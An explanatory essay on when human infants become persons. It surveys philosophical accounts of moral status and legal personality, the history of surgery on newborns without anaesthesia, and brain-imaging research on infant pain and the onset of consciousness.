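# When infants become persons: consciousness, moral status, custom and law

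## What are we asking when we ask whether a baby is a person?

The question of when a human infant becomes a person belongs to moral philosophy, anthropology and law, and research on the infant brain bears on it too. Some philosophers place the change after the toddler years, while some religious traditions place it at conception. Nearly all lawyers treat every living newborn as a person. These answers differ partly because people disagree about babies and partly because they use the word "person" for several different things.

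Take a girl born two days ago after a pregnancy of normal length. She is healthy, her parents have not yet settled on a name, and a nurse is about to prick her heel for a routine blood test. Someone who asks whether she is a person could want to know any of the following:

- Does she have experiences? When the lancet goes in, does it hurt her, or does her body merely react?
- Is she aware of herself, and can she reason?
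- Does she have a right to life as strong as her mother's?
- Do her community and the law recognise her as one of their own?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A baby might feel the prick of a lancet without any idea that she is the one feeling it, and the law might protect her life before anyone has named her.

### The terms

Consciousness, or sentience, means having any experience at all, such as pain or the comfort of being held. If the heel prick hurts the girl, she is conscious, even if she forgets it within seconds. DeGrazia and Millum use a narrower definition in *Moral Status*, a chapter of their book on bioethics, where sentience is the capacity for at least some pleasant or unpleasant experiences. A baby who saw light and heard voices but neither liked nor minded any of it would be conscious in the wide sense but would not meet their definition. A baby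 who feels pain meets both.

Self-awareness means being aware of oneself as a distinct being, and it comes in degrees. A baby who could tell the touch of her own hand on her cheek from the touch of a nurse's would have a little of it. DeGrazia and Millum describe a two-year-old who has a good deal more. He is being toilet trained and wants to do a good job today so that his mother will be pleased when she gets home from work. He has some sense of himself as someone who will still exist that evening.

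Sapience covers the higher capacities of reasoning, planning and reflecting on oneself. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, define it as "a set of capacities associated with higher intelligence", and give as examples self-awareness and being an agent who responds to reasons. They say human infants do not meet the criteria. A child who leaves the last biscuit because her brother has had none is responding to a reason in this sense, but a baby who turns away from the breast because she is full is not yet doing so. With babies it helps to keep self-awareness and sapience apart, since a bare sense of one's own body requires far less mental ability than weighing reasons.

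A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. The nurse may have two reasons to soothe the girl after the test: the crying distresses her parents, and the girl herself may be in pain. Only the second reason concerns the girl's moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* applies the same distinction to killing. A father has a special reason not to kill his child because he is her father, but her moral status gives everyone a reason not to kill her, including a stranger or an intelligent Martian.

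Many philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees, and they call the highest degree full moral status. There is a very strong presumption against killing or experimenting on a being with full moral status, even to save several others. Some philosophers add that there are strong reasons to help such a being and to treat it fairly. All beings with full moral status have it equally, but it does not give them every adult freedom. People ordinarily grant it to a seven-year-old, for example, though her parents may still overrule her for her own good. A person in the moral sense is a being with full moral status, and people usually have this sense in mind when they say that a baby has the same right to life as anyone else.

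Social personhood is a community's recognition of someone as a member, often through a name or a rite. Some societies wait before giving either, so two equally healthy babies of the same age can differ in social personhood because of where their parents live.

Legal personality is the ability to hold rights in law. *At the Edge of Viability* describes it as a role that carries rights and duties, which companies and states can fill as well as human beings. A company feels nothing, so legal personality cannot be evidence of consciousness. A right-holder also doesn't have to understand her rights. Furlan (2022), in *Mary Anne Warren and the Boundaries of the Moral Community*, quotes with approval the point that small children have rights they cannot claim themselves, because other people can claim those rights for them.

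### Locke's definition and what became of it

Many modern philosophers start from John Locke's definition of a person, which is more than three hundred years old. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke wrote that a person is "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and that can regard itself as the same being at different times and places.

Locke distinguished "person" from "man", by which he meant a living animal with the human form. He thought we would call a creature of our own shape a man even if it never had more reason than a cat, and would call a parrot that could philosophise a very intelligent parrot. An embryo and the adult it grows into are the same man because they share one continuous life. By these definitions the two-day-old girl is a human being, but it is hard to see how she could be a person.

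But Locke was asking who is accountable for an action. He called "person" a forensic term, meaning that it concerns judgement and punishment, and he applied it only to intelligent agents "capable of a law". His best-known illustration is a prince whose soul, with all its memories, passes into the body of a cobbler. The neighbours would see the same cobbler, but he would be the same person as the prince and accountable only for what the prince had done. Nobody holds a two-day-old accountable for anything, so leaving babies out of this definition made little difference to Locke's argument. His chapter does not discuss whether it is wrong to kill a human being who is not a person.

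Later philosophers kept Locke's definition and argued that if reason and a sense of one's own continuing life make someone a person, they may also explain why killing a person is so grave a wrong. More recently, DeGrazia and Millum have followed Locke in defining a person as a being with a "narrative identity", an understanding of herself as lasting through time and having something like a life story. Cognitively normal human beings past the toddler years have one and newborns do not, "yet they surely have moral status". DeGrazia and Millum concede that nearly all lawyers and laypeople, and some philosophers, use the word "person" to include newborns.

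The two usages are easily confused. A philosopher who says that a newborn is not a person may mean only that the newborn cannot yet think about its own past and future. A listener who uses the word in the moral sense takes this to mean that the newborn's life lacks full protection. Some philosophers do mean both, but the second claim needs its own argument.

It is also unclear what "becoming" a person would involve. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* (2025) describes two versions. On the first, being a person is a phase, like being a teenager, which the same individual enters some time after birth and may leave before death. On the second, the person is a new entity that replaces the infant once the right capacities have developed. The second version has the odd result that none of us was ever a newborn. A parent who keeps a baby album plainly thinks that the child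 in it and the eighteen-year-old are the same individual, and the phase version is consistent with that belief.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Most of the philosophical argument about infants is an attempt to deal with three claims, each of which looks reasonable taken alone:

1. Newborn babies have a full right to life.
2. Only beings with advanced mental capacities, such as reasoning and awareness of themselves over time, have a full right to life.
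3. Newborn babies lack those capacities.

If only beings with advanced capacities have the right, and newborns lack those capacities, then newborns do not have the right. Anyone who thinks newborns do have it must reject at least one of those two premises.

Most people believe that newborns have a full right to life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this part of the "commonsense view", which ranks infants above most animals and equal to adults.

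The idea that the right depends on advanced capacities appeals to philosophers because it explains, without simply favouring our own species, why killing a woman is worse than killing a dog. The philosopher McMahan observes that people who defend human equality usually appeal to capacities such as self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy. Most of these capacities come in degrees, so anyone who appeals to them must also say how much is enough. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* addresses this difficulty.

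What newborns lack depends largely on what "capacity" means. A sleeping adult still has the capacity to reason because she only has to wake up, whereas a newborn has to grow for years first. McMahan notes that, on the ordinary understanding of the word, newborns have only the potential for such capacities.

The capacity view denies that newborns have a full right to life. Its best-known defenders are Michael Tooley, in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), and Peter Singer. Its supporters can still think that killing a baby is almost always very wrong, because it devastates the parents or deprives another couple of a child they would have adopted. But these reasons concern harm to other people, and most people who recoil from infanticide think it wrongs the baby.

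The other main families of answers keep the baby's right and deny that advanced capacities are the only way to have one. They disagree about what else will do:

- Some lower the bar to rudimentary capacities such as feeling pleasure and pain. A conscious newborn then qualifies, but so do most animals.
- Potentiality accounts count the prospect of developing advanced capacities. That protects healthy newborns, and it also protects early fetuses. It leaves out a baby whose impairment is so severe that she will never reason.
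- The kind view holds that every human being has full moral status as a member of a rational kind. Its defenders have to explain why membership should matter in an individual who lacks the very features that make the kind special.
- Relationship accounts appeal to ties between the baby and other people, such as being someone's child. They struggle to say why a stranger outside the relationship would wrong the baby by killing her.

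Very few philosophers claim that newborns have advanced capacities, in the ordinary sense of "capacity". Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, comes closest when she describes infants as rational agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes her to mean that they belong to the kind "rational agent", which would make hers a version of the kind view. If newborns turn out to have some sense of their own bodies, that would matter to anyone who requires very little for personhood, but it would fall far short of the planning and reflection usually required on the capacity view.

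Each of these answers has problems, and the same encyclopedia entry finds none that fully accounts for the commonsense view. Simply maintaining that the baby has a right to life is also difficult. In *Infanticide*, McMahan (2007) argues that this belief is hard to reconcile with other beliefs many people hold. Many would allow a woman to end a pregnancy in the sixth month for the sake of her own health, even when the fetus is healthy and could survive outside her. A baby born prematurely may be younger and less developed than that fetus. If both have the same moral status, either the abortion is harder to defend than people suppose or the baby's right to life is weaker than they suppose.

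### How to count a baby's age

McMahan's argument depends on the fact that birth can come at very different stages of development, so the units need some care. Doctors count gestational age from the first day of the mother's last menstrual period, which makes it about two weeks longer than the time since conception. A birth at 37 to 41 completed weeks is at term, and an earlier one is preterm. A newborn is a baby in its first month after birth, and an infant is a baby in its first year. (Lawyers have sometimes used "infant" for anyone below the age of majority, which can mislead readers of older cases.)

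"Newborn" therefore describes how long a baby has been outside the womb and indicates very little about how mature it is. McMahan estimated that infants and fetuses overlap in age by about four months, since a fetus can survive delivery at about five months and some babies are born after nine. Researchers who study preterm babies often add the weeks since birth to the gestational age at birth. A baby born at 28 weeks who is now eight weeks old counts as 36 weeks, which makes her less mature than the two-day-old girl was at birth. A finding about "newborns" may be true of only one of them.

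### Facts about babies and judgements about them

This debate includes descriptive claims about what babies can do or what people believe about them, and moral claims about how we ought to treat them. Neither kind of claim is enough to establish the other.

Beauchamp (1999), in *The Failure of Theories of Personhood*, asks the reader to imagine a being that is rational, self-conscious and acts on purpose, such as a computer, a dangerous predator or an evil demon. We can't conclude anything about how to treat it from those abilities without a moral principle, such as respect for persons, and that principle needs its own defence. Similarly, suppose research shows that the lancet hurts the girl. To conclude that the nurse should not prick her heel for no purpose, we also need the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without good reason. We still need the research, because the principle doesn't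 tell us whether a heel prick causes pain.

What people believe can't settle whether a baby is a person either. Whole societies have denied equal standing to foreigners, women and racial minorities, and doctors in the United States once let some babies with Down syndrome die. That people thought and acted this way doesn't show that they were right. Customs are also easy to misread. Parents who wait ten days to name a child may still be certain that killing her before then would be terribly wrong.

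The word "person" seems to describe and to judge at once, which makes it easy to slide from one sort of claim to the other. Furlan treats personhood as a good example of what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a "thick" ethical concept, like "cruel". Tooley used "person" as a purely moral term in the 1970s but recommended a purely descriptive use in 1983. When Macklin (1983) surveyed the field in *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature*, she found no serious proponent of a strictly scientific test for when personhood begins, although opponents of abortion in American politics were then calling scientists to testify about the beginning of human life. She concluded that every definition was a proposal about how to use the word, and that writers' values had usually shaped the proposal before the argument began. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the definitions, but it does not refute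 any of them, since a writer with a motive may still have a sound argument.

*The End of Personhood* proposes that bioethics drop the word "personhood" and ask directly how we ought to treat a given being, and why. This would make the case of the girl in the hospital clearer, since we would ask whether the lancet hurts her and what we owe her if it does. The proposal would be harder to carry out elsewhere, because courts still have to decide who can hold rights, and families will go on marking the day when a baby becomes one of them.

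## Do newborn babies feel pain?

Most doctors and nurses now accept that a heel prick hurts a newborn. In the 1980s many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain even during surgery, and babies had operations with little or no anaesthesia. Opinion changed partly because of new experiments and partly because of one family's experience.

### Jeffrey Lawson's operation

Jeffrey Lawson was born in February 1985, after 26 weeks of pregnancy. Surgeons operated to tie off a blood vessel near his heart that normally closes after birth but had stayed open. Chamberlain (1999), a fierce critic of such operations who drew on the mother's account, writes in *Babies Don't Feel Pain* that they cut Jeffrey from the breastbone round to the backbone and pried his ribs apart. The only drug he received was Pavulon, which paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain. Scientific American's *When does consciousness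 emerge in babies?* recounts that he was awake throughout the operation, and he died five weeks later.

A doctor had assured Jill Lawson that her son Jeffrey would have an anaesthetic, but she learned from his medical records that he had not had one (Kahler, 2001, *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals*). The anaesthesiologist told her that nobody had shown that premature babies feel pain. After The Washington Post published her story, other parents came forward with their own.

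Anand and Hickey (1988) called the use of minimal or no anaesthesia in newborns "widespread", particularly in premature babies, in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, a review in the New England Journal of Medicine. This often meant nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and a drug that paralysed the baby. Practice varied, though, and some hospitals had given newborns proper anaesthesia for twenty years. When a newspaper article claimed that almost all premature babies had gone without it, the assistant director of a neonatal unit in Long Beach called this "totally baseless" in a letter to the Los Angeles Times, *Search for Relief From Pain* (1991).

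Doctors who withheld anaesthesia feared that the drugs would harm or kill fragile babies, and many also believed that newborns felt little pain. In the 1940s Myrtle McGraw of Columbia University pricked 75 children with a blunt safety pin at intervals from birth to the age of four. Some babies who were hours or days old did not respond, but those who did usually cried and made diffuse body movements. McGraw concluded that babies have an abnormally weak sense of pain for the first week or so, and that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is too immature for them to tell where the pain comes from. Chamberlain objects that she made no allowance for the anaesthetics mothers received in labour, which could have made their babies drowsy.

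Other doctors pointed out that many of a newborn's nerves lack myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals. Anand and Hickey replied that pain signals in adults also travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Signals are slower without it, but in a baby they have a shorter distance to travel. Some doctors also thought that pain mattered less if the baby would not remember it, but an adult who will forget an operation can still be in agony during it.

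### What anaesthesia did for the babies who got it

At Oxford in the 1980s, Kanwaljeet Anand was measuring how newborns' bodies reacted to surgery. Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green (1987), in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery*, studied 16 preterm babies who needed the same operation as Jeffrey. All received nitrous oxide and curare, a paralysing drug. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid.

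The babies who were not given fentanyl had significantly larger surges of adrenaline and other stress hormones, and their blood sugar rose further. Urine tests two and three days later indicated that they were still breaking down more muscle. They also had more trouble with circulation and metabolism after the operation. The trial had too few babies to show whether fentanyl saved lives, and the researchers said only that it might improve recovery.

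A second trial, *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (1988), compared nitrous oxide and curare with and without halothane, an anaesthetic gas, in 36 newborns. Anand and Hickey report that halothane also reduced the stress response.

Anand's colleagues received the work coolly at first. Newspapers then accused the researchers of operating on babies without anaesthesia, and later printed apologies, according to a summary of Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History*. The babies in the comparison group had received a treatment that was common at the time.

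In September 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended general anaesthesia wherever possible when surgeons operate on babies. *Painkillers Recommended for Surgery on Premature Babies*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the academy's reasons included research suggesting that even premature babies can feel deep pain. Anand and Hickey were more careful, writing that their data could not show whether newborns experience their bodily responses as pain in the way older children and adults do. Anaesthesia was still worth giving, because a massive stress response is dangerous to a sick baby whether or not she feels anything.

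### Detecting harm and feeling pain

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harm, while pain is an unpleasant experience. When the lancet enters the girl's heel, nerve endings in the skin send signals to her spinal cord, which can make her leg jerk without involving the cortex. Nociception can occur without pain even in someone who plainly feels pain. An adult who touches a hot pan, for example, often pulls her hand away before it hurts.

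A baby pulling its leg away is weak evidence of pain. Gursul, Hartley and Slater (2019), in *Nociception and the neonatal brain*, note that young preterm babies also pull away from a harmless touch. Crying is hard to interpret too. Babies cry when they are cold, hungry or wet, and some get high scores on clinical pain scales during a nappy change. Trained listeners can often tell a pain cry from a hunger cry, but that doesn't show what the baby is experiencing.

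Doctors can also miss pain in a baby who shows no sign of it. Anand told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that premature babies may be too weak to cry or flinch, and that a tube in the throat may silence those who try to cry. Gursul and colleagues describe babies whose brains responded to a painful stimulus while their faces stayed still.

Some behaviour is harder to explain as a reflex. In one randomised study that Anand and Hickey describe, 90 per cent of newborn boys showed changes in behaviour for more than 22 hours after circumcision without anaesthesia, compared with 16 per cent of uncircumcised boys. In a similar study, boys who had a local anaesthetic did not show these changes. A reflex alone would not last nearly a day, but a stress reaction might, and stress reactions need not be conscious.

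About half a second after a heel prick, electrodes on a newborn's scalp record a distinctive wave of brain activity. Sounds, lights and harmless touches do not produce this wave, and local anaesthetic cream makes it smaller. The wave shows that the signal from the prick reaches the cortex, which most researchers think is necessary for pain, but it does not show that the baby feels pain.

### Pinpricks in a brain scanner

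*fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (Goksan, Hartley and colleagues, 2015) compared ten healthy newborns, born at term and one to six days old, with ten adults. The researchers pressed a fine point against each person's foot, hard enough to prick but not to break the skin, while a scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen across the brain, an indirect sign of where nerve cells are more active. Parents could try the device on themselves before agreeing to the study.

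Twenty brain regions became active in the adults, and 18 of them also became active in the babies. Those 18 included areas that register where a sensation is and the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity in adults closely follows how unpleasant a pain feels. Regions that play little part in adult pain, such as the one that processes smell, were not active in the babies either.

The two missing regions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. In adults, the amygdala helps give pain its emotional significance and is involved in fear, while the orbitofrontal cortex helps people judge how good or bad something is and anticipate what will follow. Goksan and colleagues thought it plausible that newborns do not experience the full range of what makes pain awful for adults.

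The babies also responded to much weaker pricks. At a force of 128 millinewtons, about the weight of 13 grams, 14 per cent of the babies' brain volume became active, compared with less than 1 per cent of the adults'. At four times that force, the adults' figure was still only 9 per cent. Newborns may be more sensitive to pain than adults, but their thinner skin could explain part of the difference. Brain activity clearly increased with the force of the prick in adults but not in babies, though the babies received only three different forces.

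All the babies pulled their legs away, and none of the adults did. The adults, who could talk, said that the pricks hurt.

### Can a scan show what a baby feels?

The main objection to this study is that it relies on reverse inference. It treats activity in certain regions of a baby's brain as a sign of pain because pain activates the same regions in adults. But those regions can be active for other reasons. The baby might be startled, or paying attention to her foot. Ranger and Grunau (2015) warned in *How do babies feel pain?*, a commentary published with the study, that nerve cell activity does not necessarily correspond to what someone feels.

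Goksan and colleagues accepted that they could not read a baby's experience from a scan. They replied that scans can still make some conclusions more likely than others, and that the more closely a baby's brain activity matches that of adults who can describe their pain, the stronger the inference becomes. They also pointed out that computer analysis of whole patterns of activity can distinguish pain from other states in adults. Their reply seems right, since we also judge other adults' pain from indirect evidence, though adults can tell us when we have guessed wrong. But the inference still assumes that a pattern reflects the same experience in a newborn as in an adult, and a newborn's brain is wired differently.

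*Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* (Duff, Moultrie and colleagues, 2020) examines whole patterns of brain activity using two "signatures", which are brain maps that weight each area by how well its activity predicts what adults report. The first predicts how strong adults say a pain is. Researchers had already tested it in more than 40 separate groups, and it does not respond to social rejection or to watching somebody else in pain. The second tracks the part of adult pain that depends on factors such as expectation and a sense of control.

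The researchers pricked the feet of 15 newborns, and of another 22 after the hospital installed a new scanner. They scored how closely each baby's brain activity matched each signature, on a scale from −1 (the reverse pattern) to 1 (a perfect match), with 0 meaning no match. Both groups of babies matched the basic signature at the stronger force. Their average scores were below 0.02, but adults pricked with the same forces scored only slightly higher. Neither group of babies matched the second signature, although nine of the ten adults did.

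This is better evidence than a list of active regions because the basic signature is fairly specific to pain, although that has been established only in adults. Duff and colleagues did not test whether a loud noise or a firm touch would produce the same match in a baby, and they say further studies need these controls. They also used only two gentle forces, so they could not confirm within either group that the match gets closer as the prick gets harder.

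### Which parts of the pain system develop first?

Pain in adults has a sensory side (where it is and how strong), an emotional side (how unpleasant it is) and an evaluative side (what it means and what to do about it). Jones, Batalle and colleagues (2025), in *Differential maturation of the brain networks*, traced how the brain networks behind these three sides develop, using scans of 98 adults and of 372 babies between 26 and 42 weeks, counted from the mother's last period. The babies were asleep and were not pricked. The researchers measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together, which indicates how well connected the regions are.

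| Network | When its connections reached adult levels |
|---|---|
| Sensory | 34 to 36 weeks |
| Emotional | 36 to 38 weeks |
| Evaluative | Still had fewer connections than in adults at 40 to 42 weeks |

By term, 70 per cent of the sensory connections were stronger than in adults, which the researchers suggest could make it harder for a baby to tell where a pain is.

Jones and colleagues conclude that preterm babies can register the sensory features of a painful stimulus, are less able to process it as unpleasant, and cannot consciously appraise it. The first conclusion fits well with other studies, which have recorded responses in the cortex to skin-breaking procedures from 28 weeks. The other two are less certain, because scans of sleeping babies show which brain connections are available but not how the brain responds when a lancet pierces the skin, and only eight of the babies were younger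 than 32 weeks. The researchers also suggest that newborns may lack conscious awareness of pain altogether because the front of the brain is still poorly connected, but that depends on a disputed theory of what consciousness requires.

The heel prick very likely hurts the two-day-old girl, because the sensory and emotional networks are well connected at term and the pinprick studies found a matching response. There is much less evidence that a baby born at 26 weeks, as Jeffrey Lawson was, feels pain. Such a baby should still have anaesthesia for surgery, because the trials found that it helped and operating without it would be terrible if he does feel pain.

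### Feeling pain before understanding it

Together, the studies suggest that a newborn at term can feel pain before she can understand it. She may have an unpleasant sensation without knowing that a needle caused it, that it will soon stop, or even that it is happening to her. Feeling pain in this way does not require the self-awareness that some philosophers consider necessary for being a person.

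A newborn's limited understanding doesn't necessarily make her pain milder than an adult's. Understanding can make pain worse by causing dread, as it does for some people before a visit to the dentist, and a newborn is probably spared that. But understanding can also make pain easier to bear. Unlike a baby, an adult having a blood test can reassure herself that it will be over in a minute.

Pain in newborns may also have lasting effects. Kahler describes research by Anna Taddio and colleagues in which circumcised boys reacted more strongly to later vaccinations than uncircumcised boys did. The boys could react this way without remembering the operation.

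### Pain relief now

Clinicians now generally treat infant pain as real. In *Synchronous brain activity in newborn infants and their mothers*, Eriksson, Lund and colleagues (2026) start from the position that infants, including premature ones, feel and experience pain. They also suggest that babies can experience the emotional side of pain in the same way as adults. That goes further than the scans support, because Goksan and colleagues found no response in the infants' amygdala.

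Babies in intensive care still go through many painful procedures. Coviello, Frassineti and colleagues (2026), in *Pain, Opioids, and Functional Connectivity in Preterm Infants*, followed 77 babies born before 32 weeks at a hospital in Florence. By around their due dates, half of them had been through at least 84 procedures that broke the skin or were similarly invasive, such as heel pricks and the insertion of breathing tubes. An earlier review, which Goksan and colleagues cite, found that 60 per cent of babies in intensive care received no painkilling drugs, though they had an average of 11 painful procedures a day.

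Much of this undertreatment now comes from a lack of good treatments. Coviello and colleagues write that there is still no universally accepted way to manage pain in newborns, because the evidence on common painkillers conflicts. In a trial that Gursul and colleagues describe, doctors gave premature babies morphine by mouth before a heel prick and an eye examination, but stopped the trial early because the drug caused serious breathing problems. It had shown no clear benefit by then. Sugar solution, a common remedy, reliably reduces crying and grimacing, but it may calm babies without relieving their pain. In the study that Gursul and colleagues consider most specific, it did not change the brain's response to a heel prick.

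In Florence, the babies who had more painful procedures had less coordinated brain activity near term. They had also been born earlier and were sicker, so it is hard to know how much the pain itself contributed. The opioids that doctors gave to relieve pain were linked to similar differences, so a doctor may have to choose between the possible harm from pain and the possible harm from the drugs.

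Skin-to-skin contact with a parent and breastfeeding carry less risk, and both reduce signs of pain. Eriksson and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how these methods work in the brain. The team plans to record the brain activity of twenty mothers and their newborns during a routine blood test, while the mothers breastfeed and sing to their babies.

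## When does conscious experience begin?

The pain studies compared newborns' brains with those of adults who could say that a pinprick hurt. If a baby is not conscious, a match between them does not mean that she feels pain. Frohlich and Bayne (2024) argue in *Markers of consciousness in infants* that we first need to know whether young babies are conscious, because nobody has a well-confirmed way to tell whether a young baby feels pain or merely detects harm. Researchers' estimates of when consciousness begins range from the second trimester of pregnancy to after the first birthday.

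### Why babies are a hard case

The two-day-old girl opens her eyes, sleeps and wakes, and prefers her mother's voice to a stranger's. These behaviours do not prove that she is conscious, because adults take in and act on a good deal of information without experiencing it. For example, some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can point to objects they insist they cannot see, a condition known as blindsight. When the girl turns towards a face, she might in principle be doing something similar.

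The best evidence that an adult is conscious is that she says so. If a patient cannot speak after a brain injury, doctors may ask her to do something instead. A few patients who seemed unresponsive have followed such instructions inside a brain scanner by imagining a movement. A baby can neither report her experiences nor understand instructions.

Researchers therefore look for markers of consciousness. Passos-Ferreira's *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* describes how they find a behaviour or brain response that accompanies reported experience in adults, then check whether infants have it too. A baby might show the response without the experience, as with the pain scans, or might be conscious without showing the response.

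### What the main theories predict

Another approach is to start from a theory of consciousness and work out when babies meet its conditions. Suppose someone shakes a rattle beside the girl's cot.

On a higher-order theory, she hears the rattle consciously only if her brain also tracks the fact that she is hearing it. Supporters of such theories usually expect a late start, since this self-monitoring seems to need the front of the brain, which matures slowly. *Consciousness in the cradle* (Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of late-onset views on which the necessary abilities probably develop no earlier than the first birthday. That would mean a ten-month-old who screams after trapping her finger in a door feels nothing. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the theory, though a defender could reply that the monitoring is simpler than it sounds and begins sooner.

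According to global workspace theory, the girl hears the rattle consciously if information about it spreads widely through her brain, so that she can remember the sound, look for its source and react to it. Theorists who emphasised abilities like these used to deny that newborns were conscious, but Passos-Ferreira reports that some changed their minds when evidence emerged that the relevant brain systems work earlier than they had thought. The entry on infant consciousness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now lists both workspace theory and integrated information theory among the theories that put the start of consciousness at or before birth. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how far a system works as a whole instead of as a collection of separate parts, and newborn brains already work as a whole to a measurable degree.

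It is harder to say when consciousness begins if recurrent processing theory is right. Signals from the eyes pass up through a series of visual areas in the cortex, and on this theory we see consciously only when the later areas send signals back to the earlier ones. Because sensory areas mature early, supporters tended to accept that newborns are conscious. But a later experiment complicates this view. If an object appears briefly with four dots around it, and the dots stay on the screen after the object has gone, adults often fail to see the object, apparently because the dots disrupt the returning signals. Nakashima and colleagues (2021) found that the dots did not stop infants under seven months from detecting the object. Perhaps these infants have no returning signals to disrupt, in which case the theory implies that they have no conscious vision.

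Passos-Ferreira suggests that the theory's supporters could argue that babies may already have the early feedback within the visual areas that the theory says conscious sight requires, and lack only the later feedback from the front and sides of the brain, which the dots interfere with. She calls this interpretation somewhat speculative. Alternatively, the theory may be wrong, and babies may see consciously without any feedback. The encyclopedia entry classes the theory as late-onset, so a theory's prediction can depend heavily on how a single result is interpreted.

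These theories concern the cortex, which receives most of its information from the senses through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The connections between the two form at around 24 to 26 weeks of pregnancy. Many researchers therefore think consciousness cannot begin before then. Frohlich and Bayne add that young infants fall into a sleep-like state when a spinal anaesthetic blocks signals from their bodies. If an infant's brain needs incoming signals to stay conscious, they argue, a much less mature brain probably could not be conscious without them.

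In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) think that the most basic form of consciousness is feeling, such as hunger, pain or being too cold, and that it comes from the upper part of the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, rather than from the cortex. There, the ascending reticular activating system keeps the brain awake, and the periaqueductal grey makes being awake feel pleasant or unpleasant. Extensive damage to the periaqueductal grey removes nearly every outward sign of consciousness in several species of mammal, but children born without cerebral hemispheres may still respond to pain, prefer some music and recognise familiar people.

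Both systems begin to form in the first weeks of pregnancy. Sal-Sarria and colleagues find only weak evidence of mental activity at around 15 weeks. They find convincing evidence that the necessary structures exist by 23 to 28 weeks, but too little for a strong claim that the fetus feels anything at that stage. They conclude that conscious experience most likely begins in the third trimester.

The damage studies show that consciousness needs the brainstem, but not that the brainstem is enough. The children without hemispheres are better evidence for the theory, since they seem to feel things with very little brain beyond the brainstem. Even so, the evidence that they feel comes from their behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether such behaviour requires experience.

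### Faces too brief to see

An adult does not notice a face flashed very briefly on a screen among meaningless patterns. If the face is shown for longer and longer, she eventually reports seeing it. Her brain's early responses grow steadily with the length of the flash. A later response, about 300 milliseconds after the face appears, stays small while the face is invisible and jumps when she begins to see it. This jump makes the later response a promising marker of conscious experience.

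*A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants* (Kouider, Stahlhut and colleagues, 2013) looked for the same jump in 80 babies aged 5, 12 and 15 months. According to Science News' *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies’ brains*, the researchers placed electrodes on the babies' scalps and showed them faces, starting with flashes too brief for an adult to notice and then lengthening them. Babies of all three ages had a late response that jumped once the flashes reached a certain length. In the older babies it began about 750 milliseconds after the face appeared. In the five-month-olds it was weaker and began after about 900 milliseconds, three times as long as in adults.

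Kouider told Science News that the team had not expected to find the marker at five months. Victor Lamme, the neuroscientist who developed recurrent processing theory, said in The Scientist's *Visual Consciousness Emerges* that if the result is correct, babies have some sense of knowing that they see a face.

The jump is better evidence of consciousness than just a response to a face, since a brain could register a face unconsciously however long it was shown. But Passos-Ferreira notes doubts about whether the late response indicates consciousness even in adults, because similar waves have appeared in coma patients. Also, the youngest infants tested were five months old, so the experiment cannot show whether newborns see anything consciously.

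Another experiment with five-month-olds used the "attentional blink". An adult who notices one picture in a rapid series tends to miss another that follows within half a second, and this happens only if she consciously saw the first. Five-month-olds have a blink too, but Frohlich and Bayne report that theirs lasts 1,200 milliseconds, compared with 200 in adults and three-year-olds in the same set-up. If these babies are conscious, they may take in the world more slowly than adults do.

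### Tones that break a pattern

The local-global test only requires playing sounds to a listener, so researchers can use it with newborns. Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues devised it in 2009 for patients with severe brain injuries. Moser, Schleger and colleagues adapted it for babies in *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of hierarchical rule learning in newborns* (2020).

They used one low tone and one high tone, played in groups of four with a pause after each group. In one version the baby first hears the same group 30 times: low, low, low, high. The groups then continue, but a quarter of them are different:

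| Group | Does the last tone differ from the three before it? | Does the group break the learned pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low, low, high (usual) | Yes | No |
| Low, low, low, low (rare) | No | Yes |

The high tone in the usual group breaks a local rule because it differs from the tones just before it. Adults' brains can detect such a change without consciousness, so a response to it is little evidence of consciousness. The rare group, four identical low tones, breaks a global rule. Its last tone stands out only to a listener who has learned how the groups normally end and remembered it for several seconds. Adults who are awake and paying attention produce a late brain response to the broken global rule, but adults who are asleep, distracted or in a coma generally do not, so many researchers take the response as a sign of experience.

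In the other version, the four low tones are the usual group and the high ending is rare. Comparing the two versions let the researchers separate the effect of breaking the pattern from the effect of the sounds themselves.

Moser's team measured the faint magnetic fields from brain activity. They began with 33 babies and obtained usable recordings from 20, aged 13 to 59 days. The babies' brains responded to the broken local rule after 200 to 400 milliseconds, but responded to the broken global rule only in an "active" state, which the researchers identified from greater variation in heart rate.

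Passos-Ferreira treats this as strong evidence that the newborns consciously heard the tones, because nobody has observed an unconscious response to a broken global rule elsewhere. She describes the babies who responded as awake. But heart rate varies more in active sleep, the early form of the sleep in which adults dream most, as well as in waking, so a more variable heart rate does not show that a baby is awake. If some of the babies were asleep, either they were having experiences in their sleep or the response can occur without experience.

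All of the babies had also taken part before birth in a study that used identical tones, some as many as four times, so their responses may not show how quickly a baby can pick up a new pattern. Basirat and two colleagues (2014) avoided the problem with sleep in a version for three-month-olds by adding videos to keep the babies awake and attentive. They found late responses to both kinds of broken rule.

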